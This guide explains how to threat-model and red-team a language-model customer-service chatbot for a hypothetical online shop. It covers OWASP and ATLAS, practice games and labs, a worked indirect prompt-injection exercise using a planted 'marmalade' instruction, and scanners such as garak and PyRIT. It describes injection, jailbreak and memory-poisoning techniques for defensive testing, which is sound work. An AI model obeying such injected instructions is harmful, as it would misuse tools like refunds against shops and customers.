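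The easiest but weakest way to limit refunds is to add a line to the model's standing instructions telling it never to refund more than £30. The model reads both the shop's line and the attacker's message as text, and may follow either. OWASP's testing guide warns that controls that exist only in those instructions are not enforced against prompt injection. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 for LLM Applications, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and putting enforceable controls on what the system can access, decide and do.

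For the shop, that means putting the limit in ordinary code between the model and the payment service. The code looks up the order itself and doesn't read the conversation, so its checks work the same however persuasive the attacker is. It rejects any refund that exceeds the price paid or would go to a different card, and refers any other refund above £30 to a member of staff.

A developer can check this without attacking the model. The guide recommends sending requests directly to the software that controls the tool. If the developer uses a test copy with no real money to request a £500 refund this way, and the payment goes through, the limit doesn't work.

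The order lookup should take the customer's identity from the sign-in system, never from the model. The developer should test this by first confirming that a customer can see their own order, then making the same request from a stranger's account. The guide recommends this sequence for document searches, and it matters here too because a broken lookup would also show the stranger nothing, which the developer may mistake for good security. Gift recipients need to ask about orders that aren't theirs, so the shop could give them a reduced record with the item but no price or address. Someone who handles returns would probably think of gift recipients sooner than a security analyst would.

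Frameworks' defences need some thought before anyone applies them. One mitigation in ATLAS is to restrict an agent's use of tools once it has read untrusted data, for example by asking the user to confirm each action. But the chatbot reads untrusted data in every conversation, since the customer's message is itself untrusted. Asking for confirmation would help a gift recipient, who is the victim of the attack and may notice something odd. It wouldn't stop a fraudulent refund if the user is the thief, so someone who works for the shop has to confirm refunds.

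ATLAS says that an approver need not be technical and that the amount of oversight should depend on the possible consequences. This is good advice, because someone who has to approve 200 small refunds a day will soon stop reading them. OWASP's guide lists approval fatigue as something for testers to exploit.

Every defence leaves some risk. With the £30 limit, a fraudster can still take £30 per order, and one with 100 accounts can take £3,000 without staff seeing a single request. The shop could therefore also cap the chatbot's total refunds at £500 a day and send any further requests to staff. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, publishes a threat analysis based on ATLAS that has a column for this remaining risk, alongside columns for the affected components, current defences and further recommendations. The remaining-risk column is worth copying because, without it, people tend to treat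 a threat as dealt with once they have written a defence next to it.

A security analyst and a developer could do all of this for the shop, but they would also need a machine learning specialist if the shop had trained its own model on old conversations. OWASP's guide says that teams need both machine learning and attack expertise for full red-team exercises on agents.

### How threat analysis goes wrong

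The most common mistake is probably to treat a framework as a checklist. Someone could go through OWASP's ten risks, write "we have a filter" next to prompt injection, and finish with a table that looks complete without ever discovering that the order record contains a gift message. A reviewer can often spot this by looking for entries that could apply to any chatbot, such as "Prompt injection: high". An entry like "the model reads gift messages that the recipient hasn't seen" could only come from someone who had followed the data through the system.

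It also helps to distinguish "not applicable" from "not checked". The shop's staff may not know whether their supplier's system stores documents in a way that exposes it to vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect some kinds of document search. In that case, they should record the threat as "not checked" and ask the supplier. OWASP's guide counts gaps in test coverage as findings.

Frameworks also miss some threats. ATLAS had no entry for stealing data through an agent's tools until 30 September 2025, and MITRE added the publication of poisoned agent tools in July 2026. A shop that made its list of threats in the summer of 2025 and never updated it would have neither. Some gaps will remain however often MITRE updates ATLAS. For example, taking £30 from each of 100 accounts is ordinary refund fraud, which people in returns and payments know about but a catalogue of attacks on AI may not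 cover. The 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for strengthening ATLAS are mostly large banks, technology firms and security companies, and a small shop may face different attacks.

So it makes sense to finish by setting the frameworks aside and asking how people already cheat this business, and what they could do if the employee they usually have to fool were a machine that answered at any hour.

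Ranking is the hardest part to do well. If the shop raised the likelihood of a stolen key from 1 to 2, that threat's score would rise from 3 to 6 and equal the leaked address's score. Nobody at the shop could say with confidence which likelihood is right. Multiplying the ratings also assumes that a 3 is three times as bad as a 1, which nobody has measured.

Experts have the same trouble. For the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with thousands of real incidents. The voters put prompt injection first, but according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a security vendor's account of the list, the incident records alone would have pushed it out of the top ten. OWASP kept it in first place and attributed the gap to years of work on defences, which had reduced successful attacks. That may be right, but it is hard to confirm from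 a count of incidents. It is also possible that people report what happened, such as a leaked file, often without knowing that an injected instruction caused it. The evidence for excessive agency is stronger, since both the votes and the incidents supported its rise from sixth place to third. This gives the shop some reason to start with what its chatbot can do.

The maturity labels in ATLAS give some evidence of how likely an attack is, but they only show whether it has happened, not how often. They can also be wrong. In the July release, MITRE rates phishing with deepfakes (faked audio or video of a real person) as "Feasible", meaning it has worked in research, but the same entry describes extensive criminal campaigns and cites a reported $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup.

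The shop's own records are a better guide. If staff already reject 50 dishonest refund claims a month, that is a reasonable starting estimate of how many people will try to get one through the chatbot. Where there are no records, the team should give a range and check whether the order of the list changes within it. The uncertainty hardly matters unless the order changes, in which case the cheapest defence is often a sensible place to start.

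### How well novices do it

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well novices analyse threats to AI systems, with or without AI help. This is a serious gap because much of the case for involving novices depends on tasks like this one. The nearest research is about tools. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes using a language model to help analyse applications built on language models. It says that existing tools such as OWASP's Threat Dragon still require manual work and security skills, and are not adapted to threats specific to these models.

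AI help may not make up for missing skills either. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) had language models sort threats to 5G mobile networks into the six categories of STRIDE, a widely used scheme that includes tampering and denial of service. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable. However, sorting 5G threats is quite different from finding the weak points in a shop's chatbot, and the result is weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do that.

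Until someone runs such a study, a team can roughly estimate how well it finds threats by having two people list them separately and comparing the lists. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If two people each find eight threats and six are the same, they have found ten of an estimated 8 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 11. If only two are the same, they have found 14 of an estimated 32. The method assumes that the two people work independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. In practice, both will spot the obvious ones, especially if they have read the same framework, so the true total is probably higher.

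## Training and supervised practice

After a team ranks its threats, someone has to test whether the attacks work. Beginners should practise first on a system built for training, where mistakes do little harm and a supervisor can see what they did. Free games, practice labs and contests make this easy to arrange. They teach people to attack chatbots, but there is very little evidence that people who finish them get better at testing real systems.

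### What a tester has to learn first

A tester needs written permission from the system's owner. It should list the accounts and data the tester may use, the actions that are off limits, when to stop, and whom to call. The online shop can't give full permission alone, because another company runs the language model and refunds go through a payment service. The shop has to check what both allow, or give the tester a copy that isn't connected to real payments.

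Next, the tester needs a hypothesis, which is a guess that a test could prove wrong. An example is "The chatbot will describe a stranger's order to anyone who types the order number." With a guess this specific, the tester knows what to try and what to look for, whereas "The chatbot is insecure" is too vague to test.

The tester should then change one thing at a time. If someone changes the wording, the language and the account at once and the chatbot reveals an address, the developer won't know what to fix. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, taught this to 17 teenagers in two-hour workshops. The teenagers looked for bias by comparing pictures that an image generator made from two almost identical requests, such as one for a boy with a bow and one for a girl with a bow. The method is just as useful for testing attacks.

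In the same workshops, the teenagers recorded on a log sheet what they typed, what the AI produced, and whether they thought they had broken it (yes, no or unsure). A security tester's record also needs the date, the model's version, the settings and every failed attempt. Without the failed attempts, readers can't tell whether an attack worked once in three tries or once in 300.

The tester should decide what counts as success before starting. A chatbot that replies "I've refunded your order" may not have refunded anything, so the tester has to check the test copy's payment records.

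### Games, practice labs and contests

In Gandalf, a free game from the security company Lakera, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, released 279,000 attacks collected through the game. An attack counts as successful if the chatbot reveals the password, however the message is worded. The game is a good first lesson in judging attacks by their results, because evaluations of real defences often check only whether a message looks malicious.

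It can be hard to tell whether an attack succeeded, even when the goal is to extract a secret password. *Tensor Trust* (2023), which describes a similar game, counts a leak only if the model repeats the access code exactly, and acknowledges that this misses hints from which a player could work the code out. The paper also shows that some attacks take little skill. In 374 of 3,912 successful attacks in one sample, the attacker simply asked the model for what they wanted or ordered it to comply.

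Players of these games don't need to get permission, decide what would be harmful or think about ordinary users. For example, a chatbot that refused every message would be unbeatable in Gandalf, even though a shop couldn't use it to help customers.

Practice labs are closer to real work. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* has 12 exercises (six easy, four medium and two hard) from a course first taught at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Learners try to extract a password file or a hidden word, steer a model away from its intended behavior over several messages, or plant instructions in a mock web page. Microsoft's free ten-part video series, *AI Red Teaming 101*, explains the techniques and how generative models work.

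The exercises are free to download, but they require Docker (a program that runs software in sealed containers), Python and a key to a model on Microsoft's cloud service, which charges for use. A pharmacist or recruiter will probably need a developer to set them up. Four of the exercises ask learners to extract instructions from the model for making a petrol bomb or a toxin. Beginners can skip these, since another exercise teaches the same gradual technique by asking them to make the model swear about inflation.

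Software developers may want more advanced training. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a university course in which students plant instructions in a document that an agent later retrieves, causing the agent to run unauthorised commands.

In a capture-the-flag contest, players solve puzzles, and each solution reveals a "flag", a piece of text that proves they solved it. In 2020, Microsoft ran a contest in fooling machine learning systems to give practitioners experience of attacking and defending them. The AI Village, a community that organises AI events at DEF CON, held capture-the-flag contests on the data science site Kaggle in 2022 and 2023. In June 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, started weekly challenges that also help test commercial models.

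Contests can cover many more kinds of attack than a password game. But players usually only have to submit the flag, so they get little practice in keeping records or explaining a flaw to the system's owner. AI puzzles in these contests may also reach few people. Of the 15 students in a study by Kakkad and colleagues, nine had learned about attacks on websites from such contests, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning that way.

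### One lab exercise from goal to debrief

In one of Microsoft's easy labs, the learner edits a mock web page to carry out an indirect prompt injection. The gift message in the shop's order records could be used for the same kind of attack. The session below is an invented example of how a supervisor might run such a lab.

The supervisor first sets the scope. The learner may edit the mock page and talk to the lab's chatbot, but may not put the text on a real website or try it on any other chatbot. A spending limit on the model key prevents a large bill.

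The goal is to get the chatbot to end its summary of the page with the unrelated word "marmalade". Success shows that text on the page can control the reply, although a model that follows a harmless instruction might still refuse a harmful one.

The learner first asks for five summaries of the original page, each in a new conversation, and confirms that the word "marmalade" never appears. The learner then plans to add an instruction to include the word, predicts that it will work at the bottom of the page, puts it there and asks for five more summaries. None contains the word. When the learner moves the instruction to the top without rewording it, "marmalade" appears in four of five summaries.

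The learner reads the four responses that contain the word "marmalade" and finds that one is a warning to the user that the page contains an odd instruction about marmalade. The attack failed in that case, so the learner counts three successes out of five, whereas a program that only searched for the word would have counted four.

Learners using the downloaded labs have to decide for themselves whether they succeeded, so a debrief is important. In Microsoft's original course, reviewers scored the conversations and gave feedback. The supervisor can do the same by scoring the saved replies without looking at the learner's verdicts, then discussing any differences.

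They should also discuss what the results support. Three successes are enough to show that the page can control the chatbot, but they are weak evidence that the top of the page is more dangerous than the bottom. Even if position made no difference, three successes in ten tries would all fall in the same group of five about one time in six. The learner should run more trials before telling a developer that position matters. Finally, they should discuss what a real attacker could do with this flaw and how to limit the damage, for example by not letting the chatbot send email after it has read an outside page.

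The wording of an exercise's instructions may also affect its results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions from five real exercises and had an AI model carry out 22,500 attacks under the different versions. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successes, and instructions that defined the harm were associated with fewer. People may respond differently from an AI model, and a learner who copies an example can succeed without understanding why. Even so, a supervisor comparing two learners should give both the same instructions.

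### The eight phases of a full test

A lab exercise covers only part of a professional test. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides the process into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when the draft opened for public comment in July. The right-hand column below is a judgement about people who have done some practice labs but never tested a real system.

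| Phase | What testers do | What a beginner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set goals, choose the team and agree the rules | Draft the scope for the owner to approve |
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the system's design and defences, for example by inferring the model from how it refuses requests | Do this alone through the chat window, within the agreed scope |
| Attack surface mapping | Chart the ways into the system, the flow of data and the existing protections, then match them to known threats | Do this alone, given the design documents |
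| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Work alone in a practice lab, but with a supervisor on a real system |
| Persistence | Check whether an attack can outlast the conversation or gain powers the system should not have | Watch and take notes |
| Impact assessment | Measure what leaked, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is | Judge the harm in their own field |
| Reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them, and explain them to managers and engineers | Write up their own findings alone, with help on the statistics |
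| Remediation | Turn successful attacks into repeatable tests and monitoring rules | Repeat their original test after the fix |

A beginner can do reconnaissance and mapping alone and write up their own findings. Mapping is largely what the shop's team did when it listed its threats. Persistence is the worst phase for a beginner to attempt alone, because testers may deliberately corrupt an agent's memory. If they don't clean it up properly, the corrupted memory may affect the next customer.

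### Whether training works

Most of the evidence concerns whether people liked the training or thought they had learned something. *Panda or not Panda?* (2023), a typical study, reports that all participants agreed they had learned from an interactive tool that teaches people about attacks on machine learning. But people are often poor judges of their own skill. In *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games* (2017), a knowledge quiz predicted players' scores in a conventional security game, while their own assessments did not.

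Kakkad and colleagues surveyed their 15 students before and after two contest puzzles, with 15 minutes for each. In the first, students had to give a model enough examples to classify six test sentences confidently, and twelve succeeded. Only the second puzzle was an attack. Students had to feed misleading data to a bakery's chatbot until it mistook a cookie for another product. None of them solved it, though eight said 15 minutes was long enough. Afterward, students were more positive about contests as a way to learn about machine learning, but the survey didn't measure their skill. Fourteen had played in such contests before, so the results are weak evidence about beginners.

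Solyst and colleagues came closer to measuring skill. The teenagers in their study tried to break three AI systems, had a 15-minute lesson about bias, and then tried again. After the lesson, they had better-developed hypotheses about what to test and how. But the study had no comparison group that skipped the lesson, and the teenagers tested the same three systems both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

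The best evidence on what people do after training comes from education. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 87 people working in higher education who took an online course on using AI and evaluating its answers. In the course, they built 214 chatbots, 36 of which reached real users. The researchers compared the builders' test conversations with what those users later did.

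For each chatbot, researchers listed the kinds of ordinary use and misuse that appeared after release, then checked whether the builder had tested them. Builders had tested 91% of the ordinary uses but only 6 of the 23 kinds of misuse (26%). Misuse included trying to get answers to an assignment, having the chatbot write the assignment, and jailbreaks. Many builders had expected users to seek answers and had told their chatbot not to give them directly, but few had checked whether the instruction worked. Of the cases where a chatbot gave answers away, 92% involved one that already had such an instruction.

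Chatbots whose builders held more test conversations did not fail less often, although a sample of 36 chatbots could easily miss a modest effect. Xiao and colleagues suggest that teachers naturally imitate the cooperative student they have in mind when testing, and recommend teaching people to test for each kind of misuse that earlier users attempted, with at least one conversation per kind. The shop could do the same with its records of refund fraud.

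This study suggests that general lessons in evaluating AI are not enough to make people test their own systems as an attacker would. The course didn't train participants as attackers. Nobody measured their skills beforehand, so the study can't show what the course changed.

No study appears to have measured whether password games, practice labs or contests make people better at finding flaws in real AI systems. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a study of programming students, offers a good model for one. It tested how well students wrote requests that would help someone learn from an AI tool. The students were tested before a short lesson, immediately afterwards and about six weeks later, the last time on a topic the course hadn't covered. In a security version, trained and untrained people could test an unfamiliar chatbot with known flaws, right after the training and again some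 weeks later.

Supervisors can assess a trainee by planting a few flaws in a test copy of their own system and asking the trainee to find them. They should count false alarms as well as flaws found. A trainee who finds five of six planted flaws but also reports ten that don't exist still needs someone to check their work.

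## Running a first scan with a free tool

A person attacking a chatbot by hand might make a few dozen attempts in an afternoon. A scanner can make thousands, count how many succeed, and repeat them all after the developer changes the system. Several good scanners are free. The harder parts for a beginner are choosing attacks that are relevant to the system and setting up a scan that doesn't harm anyone or run up a large bill.

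### How garak runs a scan

One of the best-known scanners is garak, from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project page for version 0.18.0, lists more than 190 "probes", each of which looks for one kind of weakness. The user runs garak by typing commands, and a scan has five steps:

1. The user connects garak to the target. For a well-known model, this means giving its name and usually a key, which identifies the customer to the company that runs the model. For an application such as the shop's chatbot, a developer writes a short settings file that specifies where garak should send its messages. The scan then covers the whole application, including any filters and tools around the model. NVIDIA calls this connection a generator.
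2. The user chooses the attacks. By default garak runs every active probe, but the user can name a few or pick all those that carry a certain label, such as an entry in an OWASP list. The labels give the entry's number, so it is worth checking whether they follow the 2026 edition, which changed the order.
3. garak sends the prompts. It requests five replies to each one by default, since a model may answer the same message differently each time. Some probes have a fixed list of prompts, while others adapt to the target's replies. An optional step, which NVIDIA calls a buff, rewrites each prompt first, for example by translating it.
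4. A judge labels the replies. NVIDIA calls garak's judges detectors, and each checks for the failure that the probe is trying to cause. Judges make mistakes in both directions, so these labels are provisional.
5. The user reads the results. For each probe and detector, garak prints a row with a pass or a fail, the failure rate and two numbers.

A result of 830/840 means that 830 of 840 replies were acceptable, so the attack success rate is 10 in 840, or about 1.2%. The 840 replies come from only 168 different prompts, with five replies to each. A single bad reply is enough for a "fail", so a "fail" can mean an attack success rate of 0.1% or 90%.

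garak also saves three files. One lists errors, one records every attempt, and the "hit log" contains only the attempts that the detectors counted as successful. Beginners should probably open the hit log first, because ten real replies will teach them more about the problem than a percentage.

A good score also may not carry over to the next model. In an example from NVIDIA, ChatGPT was much more vulnerable than an older, weaker model to attacks that hide an instruction in an encoding, such as one that email programs use for attachments. This was probably because the older model couldn't decode the instructions and so couldn't follow them. The shop should therefore scan again if its supplier upgrades the model.

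A beginner can practise on two dummy targets that come with garak before connecting it to anything that costs money. One repeats whatever garak sends, and the other returns an empty reply. Scanning the second shows how a broken connection can make a chatbot look very safe, because a judge that searches for harmful content won't find any in an empty reply.

### Choosing between the tools

Microsoft's AI red team started PyRIT as a set of one-off scripts and later used it in more than 100 operations, according to Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, in *PyRIT*. Its main strength is attacking over a whole conversation. A second model writes a message, reads the target's reply and tries something else. In a demonstration, PyRIT used OpenAI's GPT-4o this way to extract the passwords for the first four levels of the password game Gandalf.

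Microsoft's *PyRIT* page for version 1.2.1 describes three ways to use the toolkit: a scanner run with typed commands, a web browser interface, and a library for people who write their own Python code. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, a scan combines a target with a "scenario", a package of attacks, data and judges for one kind of problem. One command suits automatic checks that run the same way each time, and another suits exploring and comparing results. The ready-made scenarios include one that uses encoding attacks from garak.

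Promptfoo is better suited to developers who want to test an application every time they change it. The developer lists the tests in a settings file, which can be stored with the application's code. Promptfoo can also generate attacks tailored to the application. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 products, recommends Promptfoo for this repeated testing. According to the comparison, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, and its free edition allows 10,000 probes a month.

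The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is more a framework for building tests than a scanner. The user writes a dataset of questions, a "solver" that gets the model to answer them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. This usually requires Python, though Inspect includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations. It is especially useful for agents because it can run their code in an isolated environment, require approval before they use a tool, and limit how long a test runs. The institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) is still labeled beta, and the project reached 0.3.288 six weeks later, so testers need to record which version they used.

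AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, also examines the software around a model. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, argue that no single technique can test every part of an agent. For example, nobody can write a simple text-matching rule that decides whether a model has fallen for a jailbreak. Reading source code, on the other hand, usually can't prove that a running server is open to anyone without a password. AI-Infra-Guard therefore has a different method for each of four layers:

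- For infrastructure, it recognises more than 75 AI software components and compares them with over 1,400 rules about known vulnerabilities.
- For the tools that an agent can call, a language model reviews the code and descriptions for traps and mistakes.
- For the agent's behaviour, the program talks to the running agent and tries to get it to reveal secrets, misuse its tools or exceed its authority.
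- For the model, the program applies more than 26 ways of disguising or developing a harmful request to prompts from 16 datasets.

Agent Security Index warns that AI-Infra-Guard's web platform has no login, so nobody should put it on the public internet. Yang and colleagues themselves list services without a login among the most serious weaknesses in AI software.

| Tool and version | What the user needs | Best for |
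|---|---|---|
| garak 0.18.0 | Typed commands, and a settings file for an application | A one-off check against many known attacks |
| PyRIT 1.2.1 | Typed commands or a browser, after someone has set it up | Attacks that develop over a conversation, repeated checks by a security team |
| Promptfoo 0.125.1 | A settings file that lists the tests | Repeated checks during development |
| Inspect 0.3.288 | Usually Python | Custom tests of an agent in an isolated environment |
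| AI-Infra-Guard 4.6.9 | A private server, and a language model to run most of the tests | An agent together with its tools and servers |

The first two versions were current in early December 2026, and the others come from Agent Security Index's comparison of 9 November.

The choice matters most for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) describes hands-on tests of PyRIT from the alliance's joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange. The alliance found that PyRIT tests how a model responds to attacks but has no built-in way to run an agent's tools or check its permissions. If a tester tells a model that it has temporary administrator rights, for example, those rights exist only in the conversation. The result shows whether the model would try to abuse them, but not whether the real system would let it.

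The alliance also complained that PyRIT lacked an official library of attacks, so users had to build their own datasets. This seems less of a problem now that the scanner comes with ready-made scenarios for jailbreaks, leaks, scams and other risks. It helps to check the projects' own pages when comparing these tools, since a review can be out of date within months.

### A first scan of the shop's chatbot

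For the shop, garak is a reasonable place to start. A developer and a security analyst could set up the first scan together, after checking that the model's supplier allows it. The figures below are invented.

They should scan a test copy instead of the live chatbot. A successful attack on the live chatbot might issue a real refund, and garak's report would include any real address the chatbot revealed. Thousands of messages could also slow the service for customers. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives the same reason for testing agents in isolation, since an agent with access to critical systems could damage them during a test. The copy needs the same model, standing instructions and permissions as the original, or the scan will measure a different system. The copy's payment service should record refund requests without sending money.

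Next, the developer fills the copy with fake customers and orders. Putting a made-up word, such as "Quennelby", in each fake address makes leaks easy to find with a text search. If the word appears in a reply to a different customer, the chatbot has leaked the address. Security staff call these markers canary tokens, and Yang and colleagues use them to confirm leaks from agents. The search would miss a partial address that leaves out the word, so someone should still read a sample of the replies.

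The team then sets a spending limit with the supplier. Suppose each message costs 2p, largely because the model processes its standing instructions and the order record every time. Sixty prompts with five replies each would then cost £6 for 300 messages. If all 190 probes contained 100 prompts each, the default scan would send 95,000 messages at five replies per prompt and cost £1,900. Attacks or judges that use a second model cost extra.

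A small scan is cheaper and easier to understand. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) started with a published collection of 560 attacks, all variations on one jailbreak, and picked 25 for their test. Running hundreds of similar attacks isn't always feasible when the aim is to find out whether a system is vulnerable at all. All nine language models they tested were vulnerable to some extent.

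The shop should pick its attacks from the list of threats it has already made. Doing so reveals how much of the list a standard scan leaves out:

| Threat | What garak can test | What the team has to check itself |
|---|---|---|
| A customer gets an undeserved refund | Whether typed instructions can take over the chatbot's reply | Whether the fake payment service recorded a refund |
| A stranger gets a customer's address | Nothing that knows about the shop's orders | Whether the marker word appears when one fake customer asks about another's order |
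| A thief finds the payment key | Nothing | Where the shop keeps the key and who can read it |
| A gift message contains hidden instructions | Whether the chatbot follows instructions inside a document | Whether it follows a harmless instruction in a fake order's gift message |
| Someone floods the chatbot with messages | Nothing worth running | Whether the message limit and spending cap work |

garak covers two of the five threats, and both only in part. For the gift message, its standard probe puts the document and the hidden instruction into the chat message. In the shop, the text would arrive through the order database, where the software might treat it differently.

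Before starting the scan, the developer should send a few ordinary questions through garak's connection and read the answers. The copy may have the same limit on messages per account as the live chatbot. If it does, most of the replies might be notices to try again later, which a judge could count as successful defences. The developer can lift the limit for the scan and test the limit separately.

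Five replies per prompt are enough to find attacks that usually work, but not those that work occasionally. If an attack succeeds one time in ten, the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 20 replies, the chance of missing it falls to 12%, but the scan costs four times as much. Lempinen and colleagues let users choose the number of runs because a system that can do a lot of damage justifies a higher bill. The shop could use 20 replies for attacks that might lead to a refund and five for everything else.

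Suppose the chatbot promises an undeserved refund in six of the 300 replies, and the fake payment service records four requests for £30 and none for more. The attack worked on the model, but the £30 limit held, which garak's report alone would not have shown. The shop might accept this result or lower the limit.

The team should keep the full report with its other test records and repeat the scan after each change to the chatbot. If it wants a scan every night, Promptfoo may be more convenient. If each message counts as one probe, 300 messages a night come to 9,000 in a 30-day month, which is just within Promptfoo's free limit, but raising the number of replies per prompt to 20 would exceed it.

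### How much expertise the tools replace

In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a free tool that automates attacks on older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers. MITRE (2023) then announced Arsenal, a tool it built with Microsoft to connect Counterfit to CALDERA, MITRE's program for imitating hackers. Arsenal was meant to let security staff emulate attacks accurately "without having a deep background in ML or artificial intelligence", but it launched with only a limited number of attacker profiles.

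By contrast, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes Counterfit, which Dheekonda helped create, as powerful for specialists in machine learning security but too complex for non-experts who need routine checks. Users have to understand the families of attack, adjust settings for each type of data and combine the steps themselves.

These accounts could both be true. MITRE was describing Arsenal, and its announcement presented Counterfit alone as a tool for machine learning researchers. Dheekonda and colleagues were describing Counterfit without Arsenal. Watching security analysts try the tool would settle the question, but neither source reports doing this. Both also had something to promote. Dheekonda and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which sells red-teaming software, and they go on to present an AI agent that runs attacks from plain-English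 instructions.

They make a similar complaint about newer tools, arguing that PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo still require users to write code, configure settings and interpret output files. They also point out that adding attacks can make a tool harder to use, because someone has to know which ones to try. A beginner would probably struggle to choose among garak's 190 probes. But a basic garak scan needs only typed commands, so their claim about writing code is too strong for that tool.

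A more basic obstacle is getting the tools to run at all, because they often need conflicting versions of the same supporting software. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) describes BlackIce, a toolkit from the data company Databricks that packages 14 free tools in a single Docker container, so that users can start them without installing each one. It is modeled on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hundreds of conventional security tools. The paper divides the tools in BlackIce into "static" tools, such as garak and Promptfoo, which require little programming, and "dynamic" tools, such as PyRIT, which users can extend in Python.

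Because of these conflicts, three of the older tools in the dynamic group needed separate environments within the package. BlackIce also fixes the version of each tool. This helps two teams repeat the same test, but they have to rebuild the package to get newer attacks. Kaplan and colleagues say BlackIce suits novices as well as experts, but they report no trial with novices.

Other projects have replaced typed commands with a graphical interface. In *Demo*, Nguyen (2025) presents ViolentUTF, which lets users run PyRIT and garak from a web page. Nguyen designed it for people who don't program, such as ethicists and compliance officers, and reports that a large US government department was using it to test an application. The demonstration compared how well 21 models reasoned about employees who follow or break security rules, but it did not test whether an ethicist could use the interface.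 The code was in a private repository, and readers had to ask Nguyen for access.

PyRIT's browser interface, CoPyRIT, is available to anyone. Microsoft describes a chat page where the user can type attacks, attach files and return to an earlier point in a conversation to try a different message. A second page lists past attacks, their outcomes and who ran them. Someone still has to start the server and enter the target's web address, and usually a key. In the shop, the developer could do this once, and then a member of the returns team who has never used a command line could try the excuses that dishonest customers use.

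Even with an easier interface, a beginner who gets a low attack success rate can't easily tell whether the system is secure or the attacks were weak. Lempinen and colleagues summarise earlier research that found garak had a high margin of error and relied heavily on fixed sets of attacks. The same research found that PyRIT's single-message attacks succeeded relatively rarely and that using PyRIT well required a lot of skill at writing prompts. Some of this may be out of date, since garak now includes probes that adapt to the target.

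The tools have removed most of the need to write attack code, and packages such as BlackIce make installation easier. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) even addresses developers who have to look up what a jailbreak is. But in the shop's scan, the team still had to work out which threats mattered, plant the marker word, notice that the chatbot was returning error messages and check the payment records. These tasks required knowledge of security or of the shop, but not machine learning expertise.

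### Whether free attack tools help attackers more

PyRIT's makers acknowledge that it could also help attackers. Lopez Munoz and colleagues say it makes attacking machine learning systems easier, which they want for security researchers. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), PyRIT can jailbreak a target automatically by using versions of powerful models that lack the usual restrictions, and a more powerful tool can do more good or more damage.

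The argument for publishing such tools comes largely from conventional security. Sinha and colleagues point to Kali Linux and Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attacks. They accept that criminals may misuse these tools but argue that defenders benefit more. Free tools make the search for flaws quick and repeatable, so an owner can fix many before releasing a product. They also make it easier to deal first with simple weaknesses, where attackers usually start. NVIDIA gives a related reason for keeping its *garak* scanner free, which is to "lift the LLM security poverty line". A small company can't pay for a professional red team, while a criminal group may be able to write its own attacks.

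Criminals do misuse legitimate security tools. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 report on cybercrime by the security company Sophos, and an earlier report by Trend Micro, another security company, on ransomware gangs that used legitimate tools in their attacks. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment. Tools written for network administrators or professional testers can help them move through a company's computers, and may not look suspicious there. Both reports concern conventional tools, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals use AI scanners such as garak or PyRIT. The claim that defenders benefit more is a judgement, since Sinha and colleagues give no figures comparing the harm prevented with the harm done.

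The argument is also harder to apply to AI because defenders gain from a public attack tool mainly if they can fix what it finds. Some weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, and Sinha and colleagues point out that a developer can't repair a model once people have downloaded it. Publishing an automatic jailbreak for such a model gives attackers a tool they can use indefinitely, while defenders can only add protections around the model. The argument works much better for applications. If a scan shows that typed instructions can trigger refunds, the shop can put a limit in its payment software the same day, even if nobody ever fixes the model.

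The case for publishing a tool also depends on what it does. A scanner that replays well-known jailbreaks saves defenders days of collecting them and gives attackers little they couldn't find on a forum, so there is a good case for publishing it freely. A program that invents new attacks against a particular target offers more to both sides, and it helps attackers more if the target's owner never runs it. It seems reasonable for developers of such programs to warn the makers of affected models before publishing and to hold back working attacks on systems that nobody can repair.

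The shop's decision is simpler because garak and PyRIT are already public. Anyone who can open an account with the shop can try the same attacks on the live chatbot, so the shop gains little by not running them on the test copy first.

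## Checking whether the scan's score can be trusted

A scanner's headline result is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that its judge counts as successful. As a formula:

ASR(J) = [J(x₁, y₁) + J(x₂, y₂) + … + J(xₙ, yₙ)] ÷ n

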